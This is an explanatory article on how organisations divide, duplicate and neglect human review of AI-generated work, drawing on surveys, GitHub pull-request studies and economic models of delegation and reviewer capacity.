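# How human review of AI outputs is allocated, duplicated and left unchecked in organisations

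## What counts as a review of AI work

Reviewing AI work means checking the output of generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, before someone relies on it. Consultancies, law firms, government departments and software companies use these systems to draft reports, court filings, forecasts and programs, and the drafts now arrive faster than staff can check them. Most of these organisations already had a routine for human work, in which a colleague reads the draft, a manager signs it and the client comments. Many now use the same routine for AI drafts. Whether it still catches errors depends on what each person does with the document, which can't be determined from job titles and signatures.

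### Review and approval

In a review, a person or an AI system examines an output against some standard before anyone uses it. Reading an output without applying a standard is not a review. The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, defines a review as determining whether an object is suitable, adequate or effective for achieving established objectives, which serve as the standard. ERA's *Review*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, still uses that wording, although ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has replaced the 2015 edition. imbus' *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary from a German testing company, defines a review as one or more individuals evaluating a piece of work to detect defects or suggest improvements. That definition assumes human evaluators, but organisations now also give this job to AI systems.

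An approval is a recorded decision to let an output go forward, whether or not anyone examined it. Signing a cover sheet and clicking "approve" in a code repository are both approvals. Review and approval are easy to confuse because one person may do both within the same minute. *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, assigns them to different roles. An analyst does the work and tests it. An assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, reviews those tests, adds others where they seem necessary and reports errors. An approver then scrutinises what both have done and confirms that the work received appropriate assurance. The approver's role does not require redoing any calculations, so the approval is about as reliable as the assurer's work.

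### Coverage and depth

Coverage is the share of outputs, or of the checkable parts of one output, that receives a review. It is 30% when a team reviews 30 of its 100 reports, or when a reviewer opens 12 of the 40 references in one report. Software researchers measured coverage well before AI wrote much code, and they kept it separate from how actively reviewers took part. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) includes a study by Bavota and Russo, which found that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. Some of that gap may reflect which changes teams choose to leave unreviewed.

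Depth is how thoroughly a reviewer examines an item, from a skim to re-deriving the result from its sources. Time spent is a poor measure of depth. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, a mathematical model of scientific peer review, Achim (2026) treats depth as the intensity of scrutiny and calls the reviewer's hours "verification load". A broad project can take more hours than a narrow one even when the reviewer examines it less deeply. An hour may be enough to rebuild every figure in a two-page memo but only to skim a 200-page report.

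### Testing, monitoring and audit

Three other activities produce evidence about quality, and organisations sometimes count them as review.

An automated test runs a program and compares the result with an expected one. ASTQB's *Chapter 3*, part of a syllabus for software testers, distinguishes this from review, in which people examine code or a specification without running anything. A test covers only what its author thought to write down. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, gives a hypothetical case in which AI-written code handles logins correctly and passes its tests but applies a business rule that contradicts the specification. Only a reviewer who knows the rule can catch that error. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, who said that for AI-written code they relied less on test coverage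 and more on reasoning through the critical cases themselves.

The same limit applies to the strictest automated check, the formal verification of a mathematical proof. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) discusses OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Formal verification establishes that the proof proves the statement someone encoded for the computer, but a mathematician still has to judge whether that statement matches the intended problem.

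Monitoring means watching how an output performs after release. The Government Analysis Function expects staff to keep checking, for instance, whether a model's inputs are still appropriate. Monitoring can limit the damage from an error, but only after someone has relied on the work.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary* defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. Those criteria often concern procedure. An auditor might confirm that every report carries a reviewer's signature, as the firm's rules require, without checking whether any of the reports is correct.

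### Who can check, and what there is to check

The person who prompted the AI system sees the draft first and knows what they asked for. A colleague sees it afresh and has some knowledge of the subject. A supervisor usually knows the client and the purpose better than the details, and a specialist, such as a lawyer or a statistician, can examine one aspect in depth. The recipient sees it last and may be the worst placed to check it. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials in a university course, concluded that a named tutor should check them before release rather than leave that to students.

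Another AI system can also check the work. Some software reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) first run an AI model over a change to catch common problems, so that they can concentrate on design and risk. Many also want there to be a person who can explain and maintain the change before they begin their review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a checker for solutions to scientific problems, in which one component searches for errors and another discards trivial or imaginary objections. The checker is designed to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while almost never rejecting a right one, which leaves experts fewer solutions to review.

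What all these checkers can look at is a set of separate properties, and each calls for a different action:

- **Facts:** trace each claim to evidence.
- **Citations:** open the source, and see whether it exists and supports the sentence.
- **Arithmetic:** recompute the figures from the data.
- **Reasoning:** ask whether the conclusions follow from what comes before them.
- **Fitness for purpose:** compare the document with the question the client asked.
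- **Legal compliance:** compare it with the rules that apply, on confidentiality for example.

Reviewing an output for one property leaves its other properties unchecked. UK government analysts make a similar distinction between verification, which checks whether an analysis meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. A spreadsheet can have correct sums but answer the wrong question. Bara lists typical AI failures by property, including references to studies that do not exist, numbers that look plausible individually but do not add up, and sensible paragraphs that support no overall argument. The list is a starting point that no field study has yet tested. Its main advice is "Verify, don't read", because someone reading for sense and style can miss all of these failures. Four people can therefore review a document and still leave a property unchecked.

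### An invented example: one report, five people

In this invented case, a consultancy is advising a supermarket chain on whether to close two warehouses. A consultant asks an AI system for a 30-page report, and it returns one with cost tables and 40 citations to trade studies and official statistics. Five people handle the report, and each signs it off.

| Person | Prose | Arithmetic | Citations | Signed off | Belief about the citations |
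|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant who wrote the prompt | Read | – | – | Yes | The AI system found them online, so they exist |
| Colleague | Read | – | – | Yes | The consultant opened them |
| Finance specialist | – | Recalculated | – | Yes | Somebody else's job |
| Partner in charge | Read | – | – | Yes | The colleague opened them |
| Client's project manager | Read | – | – | Yes | The consultancy checks its sources |
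| **Times checked** | **4** | **1** | **0** | **5 sign-offs** | |

The consultant corrects nine clumsy or misleading sentences. The colleague finds two more, the partner rewords a heading, and the client's project manager has no comments. The finance specialist finds a wrong total in the transport costs. Nobody discovers that three of the 40 cited studies do not exist, or that one of these is the only support for the claim that closing warehouses rarely delays deliveries.

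The last two readings of the prose are duplicated review, which is a repeated check of the same property that adds little chance of finding a new error. Not every repeated check is duplicated review. The colleague's reading repeated the consultant's and still found two mistakes. If the client had passed the report to someone who runs a warehouse, a fifth reading might have exposed a claim that nobody at the consultancy knew enough to question.

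The colleague, the partner and the client's project manager each relied on an assumed check of the citations, meaning a check that a later reviewer believes someone made earlier but that nobody made. None of them was being unreasonable, since competent people had already handled the document and nothing on it recorded what they had done. Celik and Al-Hashimi would say that the firm had run up "verification debt", their term for checking that is still outstanding when later claims or decisions come to depend on the result. On their account, an unverified claim does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional. The debt here began when the partner let a recommendation depend on a study that nobody had opened. They propose recording whether each consequential claim has been checked, by whom and when. Such a record would have shown 40 unchecked citations.

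Counting sign-offs would not have revealed the problem. All five people signed off on the report, but none of them checked the citations. The count would have been the same if all five had opened all 40 sources, or if none had opened the file. A sixth person who signed off after reading only the prose would raise the count but leave the three imaginary studies in place.

Records of activity in software projects have the same weakness. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) sorted the comments that people left on AI-written pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review before merging. Many comments told an AI agent to fix or rerun something. Even the category labelled human review combined detailed criticism with "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), because the researchers could not reliably separate the two. A count of such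 comments is evidence that people were present, but it does not measure how closely they looked.

### What generative AI changed

People assumed that work had been checked, and repeated each other's reviews, long before AI could draft a report. But AI has made drafting much faster relative to checking. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), measured the time for both on 220 tasks taken from professional work. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5, one of the models tested, produced its version about 90 times faster than the expert.

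Most of that advantage disappears once someone has to check the result. Suppose a professional asks the model once, reviews what comes back, and does the whole task by hand if the model's version falls short. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time to do the task by hand and *w* the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's version. For GPT-5 *w* was 39%, so the sum is roughly 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the professional 1.12 times faster. Models have improved a great deal since then and *w* has risen with them, but the 109 minutes do not shrink merely because the draft is better. With *w* at 100% the same formula gives a gain of about 3.6 times, and nearly all the remaining time is review. The comparison is somewhat hard on AI, since Patwardhan and colleagues left out the time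 a supervisor would spend reviewing the expert's own version.

In research mathematics, reviewing an argument can take longer than producing it with AI models. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) reports that this happened when researchers used the models to settle a question about the machine-learning method AdaBoost that had been open for nearly 15 years, mainly because the models' write-ups had gaps and ambiguities. Asking the models to criticise the proposed solution removed some false claims but missed others. The whole effort still took far less work than finding a proof unaided.

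When output grows and the number of reviewers does not, each item gets less attention. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if a researcher can write *k* times as many manuscripts, the time available to check each one falls to roughly 1/*k* of what it was. At four times the output, an hour per report becomes fifteen minutes. Ma (2026) adds, in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, that every checker has to repeat the work. To know whether a paper's claims hold, each reader must find the claims, locate the evidence for each and recover the unstated assumptions from the same prose.

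Ma also points out that a plausible paper once took expertise and months of labour, which discouraged careless work and gave readers a rough sign of effort. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found this sign failing in a study of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex prose went with a better chance of later publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among papers that showed statistical traces of AI help. This result is a correlation, the researchers inferred AI use from abstracts alone, and the data end in June 2024, so they cover only early models. Newer models write better, which gives readers even less reason to take good prose as evidence of care. Skimming for polish was always a shallow form of review, and it is now less useful because polish is what AI systems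 produce most easily.

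## How much AI work people check

Researchers estimate how much AI output people check from surveys and from the review records of software projects. In surveys, between a quarter and a half of respondents say they or their organisations check everything. The review records cover only code. They show no human review for about 14% to 84% of AI-written changes, depending on the projects, the date and the definition of a review.

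### What people say they check

Seven surveys since 2024 provide evidence on how much AI work people check. The largest is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. *The state of AI*, by the management consultancy McKinsey, covers organisations rather than individuals. Sonar, which makes code-checking software, published the *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), and Resume Now, a website that helps people write CVs, published the *AI Oversight Gap Report*. Connext Global (2026), which supplies remote staff, ran its own survey. Journalists reported the other two. *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) covers a poll by Reading Room, a digital agency, and *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) covers one by Macabacus, which sells document software to finance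 firms.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, July 2024 | People at organisations that use generative AI, from 1,491 participants in 101 countries | Share of AI content that employees review before use | All of it: 27%. A fifth or less: a similar share |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, winter 2024–25 | Employees who use AI, in 47 countries | How often they verify accuracy before using AI output | Most of the time or always: 56%. Rarely or sometimes: 40%. Never: 4% |
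| Sonar, October 2025 | 1,149 software developers | Agreement with "I always check" AI code before committing it | Completely: 48%. Somewhat: 27%. Disagree: 14% |
| Resume Now, December 2025 | 1,012 employed US adults | How they review AI output | Every time: 40%. Most of the time: 25%. Only when something seems off: 17%. Usually trust it as it is: 18% |
| Connext Global, January 2026 | 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work | How often AI needs attention | Almost every time: 28%. Sometimes: 54% |
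| Reading Room, in Salivio, July 2026 | 75 senior marketing leaders at UK organisations with revenue above £30 million | How often they review AI output before use | Always: 27%. Rarely or almost never: 12% |
| Macabacus, in Randall, September 2026 | Users of Macabacus software | Whether an AI error reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year | Believe so: 62% |

Much of the disagreement comes from wording. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 56% of employees said they verify accuracy most of the time or always, and 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. The two answers are compatible because the 66% includes everyone who had ever done so, including the 24% of employees who had done so only rarely. Someone who checks nine outputs in ten belongs in both groups. Desmarais (2025), in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it*,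 a news report on the study, wrote that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI results before using them at work, which the 56% figure contradicts.

Sonar says that "only 48%" of developers always check AI code, counting just those who agreed completely with the statement that they do. Another 27% agreed somewhat, which is hard to interpret because they may check most changes thoroughly or glance at every one. Including them would raise the figure to 75%.

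Resume Now reports that 35% of workers review AI output rarely or only occasionally, but that wording was not one of the survey's answers. The company combined workers who usually trust the output with those who review it when something seems off. A worker who reads every draft and investigates anything odd could reasonably have picked the second answer.

When Connext Global asked how much attention AI needs, 82% of respondents answered "sometimes" or "almost every time". That figure is easy to misreport as the share who monitor AI each time, but only 28% answered "almost every time". Attention could also mean rewriting a prompt or rescuing a failed task. When Connext asked what work follows an AI output, 34% named review or approval and 42% named editing or fixing.

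#### Answering for oneself and for an organisation

The 27% figures from McKinsey and Reading Room match by coincidence. Reading Room's marketing leaders described their own habits, whereas McKinsey's respondents described their whole organisation's, which is a far stronger claim. If 40% of workers check every time, as in the Resume Now survey, and those workers are spread randomly across teams, everyone would always check in only about one in 10,000 teams of ten. Yet 27% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation reviews all of its AI content.

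Some of those organisations may send everything through a single desk or have a rule that staff follow. In others, I suspect respondents described the rule but could not tell whether colleagues followed it. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than the rest to report that all outputs are reviewed. Such firms have long required sign-offs, so the result fits either explanation.

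At the other end, 30% of respondents said their organisations review few outputs, according to a blog post quoting the survey's results (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A survey of this kind can't show whether that is neglect. An organisation that generates thousands of internal meeting summaries might sensibly read few of them and still check every document that goes to a client.

McKinsey later changed the question, asking respondents for *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) whether their organisation had defined how and when AI outputs need human validation. Among the 109 "high performers", who credited AI with a significant effect and more than 5% of operating profit, 65% said yes, compared with 23% of everyone else. Because the high performers were so few, the figure across all respondents is about a quarter. Organisations that earn more from AI also tend to use it more, which gives them more reason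 to write rules, so the gap doesn't show that defining the checks improves returns.

The latest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), again covers whether organisations have determined when a human should be involved, but does not report what share of AI output people review. The July 2024 figure is therefore McKinsey's most recent on coverage, and it predates most of the AI agents that now carry out long tasks by themselves.

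#### Who was asked, and by whom

Reading Room's 27% is about 20 of its 75 marketing leaders. Even if those 75 were a random sample, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 37%.

The Resume Now sample is larger, but the published report doesn't make clear which workers its figures on reviewing cover. The answers add up to 100%, although 59% of the workers said elsewhere in the survey that they had not used AI tools for work. Either people with no AI output to review answered anyway, or the percentages describe only the 400 or so who had used AI. Connext avoided this problem by surveying only people who used AI in their daily work.

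Survey answers also vary with seniority. According to Randall, 43% of the analysts and associates in the Macabacus survey said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors. A survey that reached mainly one of these groups would get different results from the same firms.

These figures are all self-reported, and people like to be seen checking their work. The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers kept their survey anonymous but still warned that employees may have understated their careless use of AI. If they did, the true rates of checking are lower than those in the table. Respondents also decided for themselves how thorough a reading had to be to count as a check.

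Most of the sponsors gain from a particular reading of the results. Sonar sells code verification, so it benefits if people check too little. Connext Global sells staff, so it benefits if AI needs human oversight. KPMG and McKinsey advise companies on adopting AI. This doesn't mean that anyone altered the data. The commercial interest is easier to see in the choice of headline, so the raw distribution of answers deserves more trust than a company's summary of it. Sonar published its full scale of answers, so readers can see what the 48% leaves out.

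The Macabacus survey needs particular care because the company polled its own customers and Randall's article doesn't give the number of responses. Only 23% of firms had what Macabacus calls comprehensive guardrails, meaning approved tools, accuracy checks, brand compliance and structured review. A firm that recalculates every figure but never checks its slides against the house style would not be included in that 23%. More worryingly, 36% of the people who used AI daily or weekly worked at firms with no guardrails.

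The survey is still useful because it covered errors as well as checking habits. 85% of respondents spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated models and content before these went to a client, but 62% believed that an error had got through in the past year. Of that 62%, 46% chose an answer like "probably, but no one noticed", so about a third of all respondents had more than a suspicion that an error had got through.

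### What public code projects record

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, keeps a public history of who commented on each pull request and when, so this evidence of review does not depend on anyone's memory. Duma and colleagues examined the histories of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, in projects that at least 100 users had starred. They found no recorded review on 61.4% of the requests and comments from only AI reviewers on another 22.7%, so no human left a recorded comment on about 84%.

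Many human-written changes also go without review, so that figure alone doesn't show that people check AI code less. When Duma and colleagues looked at projects that had both kinds of change in their data, they found that nearly the same share of each had been reviewed.

| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
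| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| A human took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| *Among reviewed requests:* | | | |
| AI reviewers only | 58.8% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Humans only | 10.1% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Humans and AI | 31.1% | 34.3% | 21.9% |

(The paper's text gives the share of mixed reviews across all projects as 40.34%. The counts in its own table make it 31.09%, the figure used here.)

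In projects with both AI-written and human-written requests, the AI-written ones were slightly more likely to receive a review, and a human took part in about 30% of each kind. The high overall figure comes from the remaining projects. There, 74% of the AI-written requests had no recorded review and a human took part in only 10%, calculated by subtracting one column from another. How a project handles review in general seems to matter more than whether an AI wrote the change, but the comparison is rough because Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or complexity of the changes.

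Authorship made more difference to the kind of review. Among requests that received a review, humans did it without AI help for 25% of human-written requests and 8% of AI-written ones. On AI-written requests, 26% of human comments gave instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Excluding those instructions and routine commands to automated tools, requests in which a human took part received about 1.4 human comments each if they were AI-written and 2.4 if they were human-written. Some of these comments say only "thanks", so the gap is weak evidence about the depth of review, but it suggests that people discuss the code itself less on AI-written requests, even though they take part at similar rates.

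Duma and colleagues also counted requests whether or not the project accepted them. The unreviewed total therefore includes unwanted changes that a maintainer ignored or closed without comment, and nobody relies on that code. The share of merged changes that nobody reviewed is a better measure of risk.

### Whether coverage is rising or falling

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used the full pull-request histories of public GitHub projects to track the share of merged agent-written changes that had received no human review. That share fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the steady rate for human-written changes. Projects seem to have accepted agents' work on trust at first and then brought it under their usual review routine. The dataset behind the 61.4% figure was first described in 2025, so that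 figure may partly reflect the earlier period.

Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about their result because its direction can depend on who counts as a reviewer. When a developer asks an agent for a change, reads it and merges it, the change has been independently reviewed if the agent is considered the author, but not if the developer is. In the study, 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human-written changes were seen only by the person who wrote them. AI-written changes therefore receive more independent review than human-written ones if the agent counts as the author, and less if the developer does.

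I find the second definition more useful for most purposes. The developer chose the task and wrote the prompt, so if they misunderstood what the software should do, they probably won't notice when they read the code. But they did not write the code, and may well spot mistakes in it that they would have missed in their own.

Earlier work by Yu and colleagues, which Agarwal and colleagues discuss, suggests the opposite. It followed individual reviewers and found that over time they approved more AI-written changes and commented on fewer. Both findings could be correct. If more projects began to require human review, a larger share of changes would be reviewed even while each reviewer paid less attention.

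A smaller, more recent count is hard to reconcile with the 14%. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged agent-written changes from May and June 2026, in projects that an organisation owned or that had at least ten stars, and found no human reviewer on 44.3% of them. The gap is too large to be due to chance alone, since a random sample of 230 has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The two teams may have chosen different kinds of projects or counted different actions as a review. Amplifying also found human reviewers on 87.5% of the changes from Cursor, a coding tool, and on 33.3% of those from Claude Code, but each figure is based on few changes. The difference probably reflects who uses each tool, and for what, more than the tools themselves.

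Data from inside companies suggest that less work is checked. Faros, which sells software for analysing developers' activity logs, used two years of logs from 22,000 developers for its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Pull requests merged without any review, by a human or an AI system, rose by 31.3%.

The report gives no starting level, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. A 31.3% rise would take an unreviewed share of 10% to about 13%, or a share of 40% to about 53%. It is also unclear whether the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed merges or to their share of all merges. Merges per developer rose by 16.2% in the same comparison, so if Faros was counting merges, the unreviewed share rose by only about 13% of its earlier value.

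Faros also left out measures that had no statistically significant correlation with AI use, and it required data from only six companies for each measure it published. Comparing a team with its own past removes fixed differences between companies, but a hiring freeze or a new deadline could still have coincided with the rise in AI use.

In *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), Faros attributes the rise in unreviewed changes to reviewers who can't keep up, and doubts that teams decided to skip review. That is plausible, given how much longer reviews now take in its data, but activity logs don't record people's reasons. A team might equally have decided that small, well-tested changes no longer needed human review.

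The rise at these companies is compatible with the fall that Agarwal and colleagues found, because they studied changes written by agents in public projects. In the Faros data, agents working without human initiation opened fewer than 1% of pull requests, so people, many of them using AI assistance, opened nearly all the requests that were merged without review. Faros counts AI reviews as reviews, and the share of pull requests with an AI reviewer rose from zero in its previous dataset to 25% in this one, which should have reduced the unreviewed total. The average number of review comments per request also rose by 25%, though Faros acknowledges that AI reviewers that comment heavily may account for some of the increase. Review may be becoming more uneven, with more comments on some changes and none on others.

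### What the records leave out

A missing comment is poor evidence that nobody read the code. A maintainer can study a change for an hour and approve it without writing anything, and Duma and colleagues would count that change as unreviewed because they can't tell it from one that nobody opened. Developers who work with an agent can also read its code on their own computers before they open a pull request, which may be why some requests are merged so quickly. Amplifying reports a median of 11 minutes between opening and merging for changes from OpenAI's Codex. For half of these changes, any reading that took longer than that happened before the pull request was opened, if it happened at all.

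It is just as easy to overestimate how much people check, because a comment that says only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review. To measure how thorough the reviews were, a researcher would need to know which faults were present and how many the reviewers found.

Public code is an unusual kind of work because volunteers maintain many of the projects and can leave a contribution unanswered for months, which a law firm can't do with a client's filing. Companies can set their repositories to block any merge that lacks an approval, which would make their recorded review coverage nearly complete. AI companies have published some figures on their own reviews, but these cover only a handful of firms that build the tools themselves.

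Reports, legal filings and financial forecasts have no public record comparable to GitHub's. A word processor may log who edited a paragraph, but not whether they opened the study it cites. The remaining evidence comes from surveys, whose questions are mostly about how often people check and seldom about what they do when they check. All five people who signed off the warehouse report in the earlier example could truthfully have said in a survey that they always review AI output before using it.

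## How checking is divided among authors, recipients and supervisors

Nobody at the consultancy in the warehouse example had decided who would check what. An organisation that does decide has six main options, which it can combine. They differ in whether the checker knows enough to find errors, has time to look for them, and loses anything by not looking.

| Who checks | Knowledge | Time | Incentive | Typical failure |
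|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the prompt | Knows the request and can open the sources, but may not know the subject | Some, saved on drafting | Weak if others bear the cost of an error | Passes on work they cannot judge |
| The recipient | Knows how they will use the work, but not how the author made it | Usually none set aside | Strong, because they rely on the result | Repeats work the author could have done once, or trusts the draft |
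| A named reviewer | Depends on who the manager picks | Only what the manager frees up | Strong, because a missed error has their name on it | Becomes a bottleneck |
| Anyone, from a shared queue | Depends on who picks up the item | The group's spare hours | Weak, because leaving an item costs no individual anything | Leaves the hard items waiting |
| A supervisor, who signs off | Knows the client and purpose better than the details | Very little | Strong on paper, because they answer for the work | Signs without examining |
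| Specialists, one property each | Deep but narrow | Little needed per item | Strong within their own field | Leaves gaps between the fields |

Only a named reviewer can do well on all three counts, and only if a manager chooses the right person and frees some of their time.

### Authors and recipients

Many office workers think the sender should check AI-assisted work. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked 1,534 Microsoft employees an open-ended question about what counts as good or bad practice when a colleague's AI-assisted work reaches them. Unprompted, 63.6% said that the sender should read and verify it first. The respondents all worked for one company.

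It also takes less time in total if the author does the checking because otherwise, as Ma noted, every reader has to repeat the work. If opening a report's 40 citations takes the author 80 minutes, ten careful readers would spend more than 13 hours between them doing the same.

The trouble is that the author may gain by not checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it away and check nothing. In their illustration the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 8 points to the worker and 14 to the employer, and a failure costs them 6 and 12. The employer also counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost. For a worker of middling speed, who spends 2.5 points of effort on the task, the payoffs come out as follows:

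| | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Sends on the AI's version unread | 3.1 | 4.9 |

When the worker sends on the AI's version unread, the worker gains and the employer loses. Checking it would help the employer, but a worker who is bad at spotting errors gains too little from checking to justify the effort. This happens in the model even though nobody is lazy or overconfident about AI. The numbers are invented, and if the AI were more accurate than the worker, sending its version on unread would benefit both. Even then, an employer who loses more from each remaining error would want more checking than the worker would choose to do.

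Some authors have a strong incentive to check AI output but lack the knowledge to do so. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. The person who prompted the AI often also answered to the client, so they checked drafts carefully before sending them. But a trainer in the power sector warned that outside your own expertise "you cannot review it, you cannot check". Another participant had used AI to help write a proposal in an unfamiliar field and believed the contribution was better than many experienced people could have made, but was poorly placed to judge whether it was.

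Recipients, by contrast, care about the result but often can't test it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that customers can't easily confirm the quality of AI work that takes professional judgement to assess, as in law or auditing. *Verified, not generated* calls the expertise needed to tell usable AI output from unusable the "judgement burden". This burden falls hardest on the people who know least about the subject, who may also need the help most.

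A label asking recipients to verify a draft doesn't give them the expertise to do so. Some Microsoft employees resented drafts marked "please verify", and one compared the label to subcontracting the work to the reader. Only 1.4% of respondents raised this complaint, but 18.9% objected more generally to senders who saved themselves effort by leaving more work to the reader.

### Named reviewers, queues, supervisors and specialists

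*Verified, not generated* describes a small university course with a named reviewer, a teaching assistant who checked the AI-generated podcasts, question lists and study guides for each of five weekly topics. The assistant compared definitions with the lecture slides, made sure the quiz answers followed from the course documents, and regenerated anything vague. The share of marks below 60% fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the trend the researchers would otherwise have expected. The comparison half of the course had no AI material, so the improvement could have come from having extra material rather than from the checking. In interviews, students said the assistant's check gave them a reason to use the material, but they still questioned its content.

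One person could manage that load because it was small and predictable. A named reviewer who receives 50 reports in a week has to delay some or skim them all, and nobody steps in when that person is ill. Naming a reviewer still removes any doubt about who should do the checking, and Meta has tried this for code changes.

Work is easier to cover during absences and busy weeks with a shared queue, because whoever is free takes the next item. But reviewers can pass over whatever looks slow or unpleasant. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the survey of 239 software practitioners, 51% said they were more likely to postpone or skip very large AI-written changes that the author had not broken into clear parts, though these may be the changes that most need a second reader.

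Reviewers can cover every item but still give them uneven attention. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a review project whose 23 documents covered every chapter of the proofs, but the amount and kind of attention varied.

Supervisors have the authority to stop a bad report but the least time to check it, and requiring their sign-off does not give them more. Bara describes a related paradox in which organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, then find that validating its output requires those same people's skills. There is also no obvious check on supervisors' own AI work. Fortune (2025) quotes a worker who received a poor AI-generated document from a supervisor, felt uncomfortable asking her to redo it, and fixed it instead.

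Specialists can be quick because they look for one thing and know where to find it. At a law firm in the Kenyan and Nigerian study, a librarian checks with the official gazette and the government printers whether Parliament has changed the legislation a document relies on. Similarly, of the 171 software practitioners who proposed a usable team rule for AI-written code, 15% wanted risky changes to go to the relevant authority, such as the owner of the security code.

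The finance specialist in the warehouse example did this kind of job well, but nobody's specialism covered the citations. Writing a name beside each property to be checked would have exposed that gap. Someone would still have had to read the whole report to judge whether the figures and studies together supported closing the warehouses.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

Every one of these arrangements fails if there is more to check than people can get through. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple formula for the share of outputs that an organisation can check when human capacity falls short:

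*checked share* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*)

Here *m* is the share of checking that machines can do, *G* is the number of outputs, *κ* is the human effort each output takes, and *V* is the human effort available. *κG* is the total human effort needed, and *V*/(*κG*) is the fraction of this that people can supply.

In Gan's example, machines can do 20% of the checking and people have capacity for half of the rest. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If output doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%.

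The amount of unchecked work grows faster than its share of output. Suppose the organisation starts with 50 reports a week, each needing two hours of human checking, and has 50 reviewer hours. At 60% coverage, the equivalent of 20 reports goes unchecked. If output doubles to 100 reports and coverage falls to 40%, the unchecked amount triples to the equivalent of 60 reports.

To get back to 60%, the organisation could double its reviewer hours, halve the time each report takes, or raise the machine share from 20% to about 47%. Reassigning the work helps only if the new checker has spare hours or can do it faster. An author who already has the sources open may well be faster, which is a good reason to have authors check even when they are busy.

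Gan states that the formula doesn't give the error rate of the unchecked work or show which outputs get attention. It also holds *κ* fixed, although a reviewer under pressure can read faster. Gan's figures from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, are consistent with reviewers doing so. Since 2021 the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper, but since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident. Reviews probably became less thorough, though shorter ones could also be better focused.

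*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that organisations short of reviewers usually won't release less work, because automation is so cheap that they are under pressure to release work unchecked and let hidden risks build up. In the economic model of *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), as writing gets easier, readers ignore papers by little-known authors and accept those by well-known ones without checking. They properly read only papers by authors in between, and that group shrinks as writing gets easier still. The trend reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

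Software reviewers, by contrast, say they give more weight to testing than to reputation. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 81% of practitioners rated evidence of testing highly as a sign that a newcomer's AI-written change is credible, while only 23% rated an active GitHub profile highly. This may be because code reviewers can ask for a test result, which is much quicker to examine than a scientific argument. They may also underestimate how much reputation influences them.

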